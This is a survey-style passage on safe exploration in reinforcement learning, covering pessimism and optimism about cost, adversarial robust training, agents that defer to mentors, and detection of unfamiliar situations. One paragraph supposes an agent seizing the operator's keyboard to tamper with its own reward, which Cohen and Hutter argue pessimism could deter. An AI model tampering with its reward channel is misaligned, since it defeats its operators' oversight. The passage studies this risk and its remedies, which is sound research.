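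Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* why cost estimates tend to be too low. When an agent exceeds its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. For example, suppose two actions both cost 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. Later updates use that low estimate and pass the error on to earlier states. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two standard methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low. ORAC's lower bound would subtract a further margin from such an estimate.

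MICE stores states where the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. In simulation, it substantially reduced violations while keeping reward comparable. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The agent must still visit some unsafe states to store them, unless someone supplies recorded examples.

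### Optimism about ignorance, pessimism about noise

In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) assign optimism and pessimism according to the kind of uncertainty. Their planner, RAZER, uses an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and variance for the next state.

RAZER simulates many random action sequences, concentrates its search around the best ones, carries out the first action of the result and plans again. It looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

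$$\sum_t \Big( c_t + w_a\,\sigma^a_t - w_e\,\sigma^e_t + w_s\,\mathbb{1}[\,p_t > \delta\,] \Big).$$

Here $c_t$ is the expected task cost, which serves as negative reward. The term $\sigma^a_t$ measures aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, by the average variance the networks predict, and $\sigma^e_t$ measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. The last term adds a large penalty $w_s$ whenever the probability $p_t$ of being in a forbidden region exceeds $\delta$. That probability includes both kinds of uncertainty, so RAZER is still partly pessimistic about epistemic uncertainty. The threshold applies to each time step separately, so the risk over a whole plan can be much higher than $\delta$.

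Vlastelica and colleagues designed a maze to separate the effects of the bonus $w_e$ and the noise penalty. The agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges: a long one with walls, a shorter one without walls, and the shortest one, where strong sidewinds blow at random. Without the bonus, the planner crossed the bridge without walls and stopped exploring. With it, the planner explored much more of the maze. They then tested two planners with a fully trained model. The planner that considered only expected cost sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. Penalising noise raised this to as much as 96%, although a very large penalty made the agent too slow.

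The noise penalty also helped a simulated runner whose controls became unreliable at high speed. It helped a robot arm learn to slide a box, instead of lifting it, through an area where the arm's grip was unsteady. In another test, a four-legged robot leaned towards a target and almost always avoided a fragile object, though its movements were slightly less accurate. But the tests with the arm and the four-legged robot used copies of the true simulator in place of learned networks, so they show that the planner handles noise well when its model is correct, but don't test how it handles uncertainty about the model itself.

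Ignorance can be more dangerous than noise. Suppose a robot that has only ever walked on level ground can choose between a familiar gravel path and the unvisited edge of a cliff. With both weights set to 1 and no safety term, its scores might be:

| Route | Task cost | Noise | Disagreement | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel path | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Cliff edge | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

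The robot chooses the edge because it has never been there. The safety term helps if the designer has marked the space below the edge as forbidden and some of the networks predict a fall. If one network in five predicts a fall, the estimated probability is roughly 20%, and a limit of 5% rules the route out. But networks trained on level ground may all predict that the ground continues but differ on how firm it is. The predicted probability of a fall is then close to zero, and the robot still gets its bonus.

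Vlastelica and colleagues recognise that an agent might enter unsafe regions where it underestimates the uncertainty. They recommend the exploration bonus as a remedy because it leads the agent to gather data there. At a cliff, however, the robot could gather that data by falling. The noise penalty wouldn't help here even if the model were accurate, because a drop that is fatal every time involves no noise.

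### Optimism about oneself, pessimism about an opponent

A car's brakes have to work on roads that its designers didn't test. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) represents untested conditions as an adversary whose policy $\bar\pi$ also affects the next state. The goal is to find a policy $\pi$ for the agent that performs well against the worst adversary.

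Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, extends H-UCRL. For each pair of policies, it calculates an optimistic return $J^o$, using the most favourable outcomes within the model's error band, and a pessimistic return $J^p$, using the least favourable. It then chooses

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J^o(\pi,\bar\pi), \qquad \bar\pi_t = \arg\min_{\bar\pi} J^p(\pi_t,\bar\pi).$$

Suppose the model gives these ranges for the return:

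| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 8 to 10 | 1 to 9 |
| Brake gently | 7 to 8 | 4 to 6 |

The top of the range is at least 9 for hard braking on either surface and at least 6 for gentle braking, so the agent chooses to brake hard. The bottom of the range for hard braking is lower on ice, so the adversary chooses ice. The car then actually brakes hard on ice. If the return is about 2, the agent switches to gentle braking in the next episode. At the end, RH-UCRL recommends the policy with the highest pessimistic return among those it has tried, which here is gentle braking with 4.

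So the final recommendation is cautious, but the training deliberately combines an untested manoeuvre with the worst conditions. A manufacturer might do this on a test track, but it would be reckless on a public road. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Curi (2022) says that reinforcement learning methods need to crash the car to learn about crashing. For safety, Curi therefore uses a separate filter, which switches to a backup policy whenever it can't verify that an action is safe. The agent learns this backup policy by planning against the worst plausible outcomes.

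If the model is calibrated and the dynamics, policies and reward are smooth, the worst-case return of the policy RH-UCRL recommends comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after enough episodes. The number of episodes that guarantees this contains the factor $C^{2H}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $C$ depends on the Lipschitz constants. If those constants are all 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and the factor is about $6\times 10^{16}$ for a ten-step episode. The guarantee covers only the return and includes no separate cost limit.

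In the main tests, Curi and colleagues trained simulated robots, froze each policy and then trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall, although no method was consistently best on average returns. Only RH-UCRL kept an inverted pendulum balanced against the new adversary. The adversary's pessimism also mattered. In a test where the adversary controlled the pendulum's mass, one that used expected returns instead chose a small mass at once and never tried another, and the resulting policy performed poorly with other masses.

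### Two adversaries for two objectives

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a safety constraint. The usual way to handle one is to combine reward and safety in a weighted sum, but an adversary that minimises the sum can miss the worst threat to safety. Suppose a car is merging into traffic and its safety score must be at least 3:

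| Other driver's behaviour | Reward | Safety | Sum | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the traffic | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Blocks the merge | 8 | 2 | 10 | −22 |
| Does a little of both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The adversary that minimises the sum does a little of both, and the car appears safe with a score of 4. But a driver who blocks the merge would reduce the score to 2. The RHC-UCRL algorithm instead subtracts a large penalty only for the amount by which safety falls short. With a penalty weight of 30, as in the last column, the adversary blocks the merge.

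RHC-UCRL evaluates the agent's safety optimistically when it selects the agent's policy, as OptCMDP does, and pessimistically when it selects the adversary's. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those for RH-UCRL, regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones in the violation total. The agent may still violate the constraint while learning, and Ganguly and colleagues leave achieving zero violation to future work.

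The experiments tested RHC-UCRL on a cartpole and a pendulum, with an adversary that disturbed their motion. RHC-UCRL kept the cost within the limit on both, whereas RH-UCRL exceeded the limit on the cartpole after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. The comparison is weak because RH-UCRL doesn't take the cost into account.

### Which harms each design can accept

Optimism about cost is defensible when each violation does little harm and can be repaired, as in a simulator or with a robot that bumps into padded walls. CVaR can then protect the people who use the finished policy from rare, severe failures, but it does not protect anyone near the robot while it explores.

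RAZER's division makes sense when the main danger is noise that the agent can learn about with little risk of harm, such as wind or an unsteady grip. It can also work near more serious hazards if the designer can mark them beforehand and the model reliably predicts when the agent might reach them. It is the wrong choice when the first visit to an unknown place could be fatal.

RH-UCRL is suitable when harm comes from changing conditions or other people's behaviour after training, if an operator can stage the bad conditions where a failure does little damage. Its constrained successor is suitable only if violations during learning are also tolerable, because total violations can grow slowly and still include a serious accident in the first episode. None of the three designs is a good substitute for pessimism about cost when a single mistake would be irreversible.

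## Agents that defer to a mentor in unfamiliar situations

As Brafman and Tennenholtz pointed out, an agent without prior knowledge can't learn by trial which of several irreversible choices is the good one. Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem: one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. The safety guarantees in the earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can return to earlier states, that some policy is already known to be safe, or that similar options have similar results. Most also assume that the agent is reset after each episode. Without any of these assumptions, an agent can guarantee very little by itself.

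### Why an agent that always becomes optimal must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent whose environment may follow any rule that a computer program could simulate. The environment never resets, and its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the highest expected future reward that any policy could earn after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi(h_t)$ what the agent's own policy earns, with later rewards discounted and both values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

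$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0.$$

(A weaker version requires only the average gap to go to zero.)

This standard measures both values from the agent's current situation, so a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues prove that even this seemingly lenient standard is dangerous if the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Such an environment can give maximum rewards occasionally, but not near-maximum rewards forever.

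The proof can be told with a lever:

1. Suppose that the agent pulls the lever exactly three times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the fourth pull and gives the maximum reward forever after it. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent must also become optimal there.
3. The agent never makes the fourth pull, so its experience is the same in both environments.
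4. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the lever is within reach. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because the real environment has no heaven. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument works for any number of pulls and any sequence of actions a program could specify, so the agent must try everything infinitely often. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 pulls and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

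By the theorem, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of bringing it about. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. Incapacitation would be no loss to a chess program, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

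The second environment in the proof is far-fetched, and the theorem would not apply to an agent that could rule out such environments beforehand. The theorem also doesn't specify how long destruction would take. It is a reason not to want a guarantee that an agent exploring a dangerous world will become optimal in every conceivable environment.

An agent that explores only when it expects a higher return can stop before it learns which action is best. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and keeping to it if it gives a reward is worth about 0.59, so the agent tries it. If the action still gives nothing at step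 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, and the agent sensibly gives up. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal because it will then miss the higher rewards if they begin at step 200.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which aims only to do at least as well as a mentor. Whenever Mentee explores, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor can be a person or an existing program. It needn't be good at the task, but the designer must trust it not to explore recklessly.

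Mentee has a belief about how the environment works and another about how the mentor behaves. It measures information gain by how far new observations would shift these beliefs. Let $G_{m,k}$ be the gain that it expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. Mentee defers with probability

$$\sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big),$$

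where $\eta$ sets how readily it explores. The weights add up to 1. Because the sum includes estimates from recent steps, Mentee has some chance of deferring for a whole burst of steps, which it needs for learning about things that take several actions to reveal.

If Mentee considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy possible, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof relies on Mentee starting with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept deferring at some fixed rate, it would eventually gain more information than there was to learn. Neither result shows how long this takes. Only the exploration is safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

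Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with dispensers that often gave a reward of 1 and traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other three agents favours Mentee because they had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn from a mentor that mostly moves at random and then outperform it.

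### Planning for the worst of the likely models

To make the agent cautious when it acts on its own, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how it plans. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share $\beta$ of its belief. With $M^\beta_t$ for this set, it follows the policy

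$$\arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu\in M^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_t).$$

Unlike DOPE or SOOPER, this agent receives no separate cost signal. A disaster is an event that one of the models predicts would cut off the agent's reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen lake, take a track that fords a frozen stream, or use the road. It has three models of the ice:

| Route | Firm everywhere (probability 0.70) | Thin near the shore (0.24) | Thin everywhere (0.06) |
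|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Track | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises expected reward crosses the lake, which has an expected reward of 0.73. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.5$ does the same, because its most likely model alone has a probability above 0.5. At $\beta = 0.9$ it has to consider two models, whose probabilities sum to 0.94. The worst-case rewards across those two are 0.4 for the lake, 0.6 for the track and 0.5 for the road, so it takes the track. At $\beta = 0.95$ it has to consider all three models, and it takes the road.

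By itself, the agent at $\beta = 0.95$ might never find out that the lake is safe, so at every step it decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor only when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive number. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would cross the lake, its own worst-case value is 0.5, and the random number is spread evenly between 0 and 2. With probability 0.7 it draws the firm-ice model, where the mentor earns 0.9, and it then asks only when the random number is below 0.4. The overall probability of asking is $0.7\times 0.2 = 0.14$. If the mentor crosses safely and the probability of thin ice everywhere drops to 0.02, the other two models cover 0.98, which is more than $\beta$, and the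 agent switches to the track.

If the truth is among the agent's models, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make an unprecedented event happen. Take any event $E$ that the agent's models are complex enough to detect, such as a fire in the building. The argument runs as follows:

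1. The agent's models include one, $\mu_E$, that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.
2. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can count against $\mu_E$ more than against the true model.
3. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the set that the agent considers.
4. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else, or asks the mentor if every action has a value of zero.

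The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gave to $\mu_E$ at the start. The designer doesn't have to list the disasters or even know how to describe them. But if $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the true model and $\mu_E$ both gain probability as other models fail.

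The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious is also unlikely to be the first to do something wonderful. It can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to decide between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent would do much better than its mentor. They say that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use these patterns.

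They also suggest, again informally, that pessimism could stop an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward in at a keyboard. The agent's experience fits both a model in which the reward is whatever number someone enters and one in which it depends on whether the operator is satisfied. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects that doing so would make the operator unhappy and the reward low, so it leaves the keyboard alone.

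Nobody can run this agent in its general form, because it would have to update a belief over an infinite list of programs and find the plan with the best worst-case outcome across them. These computations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### How often the agent has to ask

With stronger assumptions, we can say how fast an agent learns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) returns to a small class of models, with finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The agent can delegate any step to an advisor. The advisor never takes an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run, and takes the best action with probability above some $\epsilon$. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor.

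The agent samples a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy for it over a stretch of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses that become too improbable, since a single far-fetched one could otherwise make it delegate forever.

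With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves that the average loss per step is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these are 0.01 and 100, ignoring constants. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the loss falls below 1, the most the loss can be, only for horizons beyond about 28 million steps. This holds even if recoverable mistakes cause no loss and the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1. However, the agent's performance approaches that of the best possible policy, not just the advisor's.

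Like DOPE, Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list with a kind of continuity that they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. They assume that

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

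In other words, doing what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

This assumption isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking goes to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. With 30,000 sections and $L = 1$, the risky action never has more than a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is taken. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 29,000 sections. It makes almost half a million wrong choices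 and has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some distance". In this setting, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm whose added risk of catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues later extended it to MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets. At each step, the agent does the following:

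1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that action.
3. If that situation is too far from the present one, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep training the standard algorithm.

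The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the total added risk over $T$ steps is $R$, the agent can lose at most about $TR$ in reward compared with the mentor, because at any step the chance that its mistakes have led it somewhere worse is at most about $R$. Regret here is the difference in reward between the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has the worst possible regret, although it would count as asymptotically optimal.

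The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Agent | Loss | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee, Cohen and colleagues | at least matches the mentor eventually, no rate | rate goes to zero, no bound |
| Kosoy | $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ per step, against the best policy | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
| Catastrophe only, Plaut and colleagues | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ in added risk | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
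| Irreversible MDPs, Plaut and colleagues | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in total reward, against the mentor | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The last rate barely improves on asking every time unless $n$ is small. Over a million steps, the formula gives 100,000 requests in two dimensions and more than 530,000 in ten. In ten dimensions, it would take $10^{22}$ steps to bring requests down to a tenth of all steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

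### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm also needs to measure the distance between situations without error, and current detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far from error-free. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 experiment by Czempin and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game where the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall.

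In the experiment, Czempin and colleagues compared rules for when the agent should hand over the rest of a level to a mentor. An ensemble and other elaborate detectors did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent handed over when its preferred action had a low probability, and under the other, it handed over at each step with a fixed probability. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. The rule would be useless if reaching the wrong goal caused immediate harm, but in CoinRun that mistake only wastes time. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors were built for. Subtle changes are especially worrying for an agent that relies on noticing what is new, because they don't prompt it to hand over.

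### Mentors who make mistakes

All of these guarantees except Kosoy's compare the agent's performance with the mentor's. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, an agent that matches the mentor may do so too. Plaut and colleagues measure the mentor's safety in the situations that the agent meets, so a mentor who is reliable only on a familiar route may be a poor benchmark. They suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent if no available mentor is almost always safe.

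Kosoy's agent is especially sensitive to an advisor's mistakes. Suppose an action leads to a trap one time in a hundred, and the advisor takes it once by mistake, without harm. Every hypothesis in which the action is dangerous implies that the advisor would never take it, so the agent rules out all of them, including the true one. It may then repeat the action until it falls into the trap.

A mentor can also be safe without recognising danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions only because these are too complicated to come up with, and might not object if they saw an agent begin one. A supervisor with a veto works better when the supervisor can spot risky actions, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. When the supervisor can't spot them, deferring to a mentor is safer, since the mentor only has to act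 normally. If the mentor never causes a particular disaster, the pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the theorem doesn't cover what the mentor does when the agent defers, and if the mentor starts a fire, the agent also loses its reason for avoiding one, because fires are no longer unprecedented.

The theory also assumes that the mentor answers immediately. A car heading for an obstacle can't wait for a reply, so Plaut suggests that agents do nothing or follow a cautious fallback policy until help arrives, much as SOOPER switches to its baseline. In a 2026 result that Plaut describes, Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. Their agent can either follow a policy learned in training or abstain for a reward of zero, and it learns nothing about the policy when it abstains. It first tries the policy in situations similar to its training, then gradually in less familiar ones. If rewards change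 gradually and the agent's actions don't affect which situations arise, its average regret goes to zero. The agent still makes some serious mistakes while learning, and abstaining has to be safe in every situation.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models that use software tools. As Plaut reports, they added instructions telling each model to quit a task whenever it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so a plain reminder to be careful might account for part of the gain.
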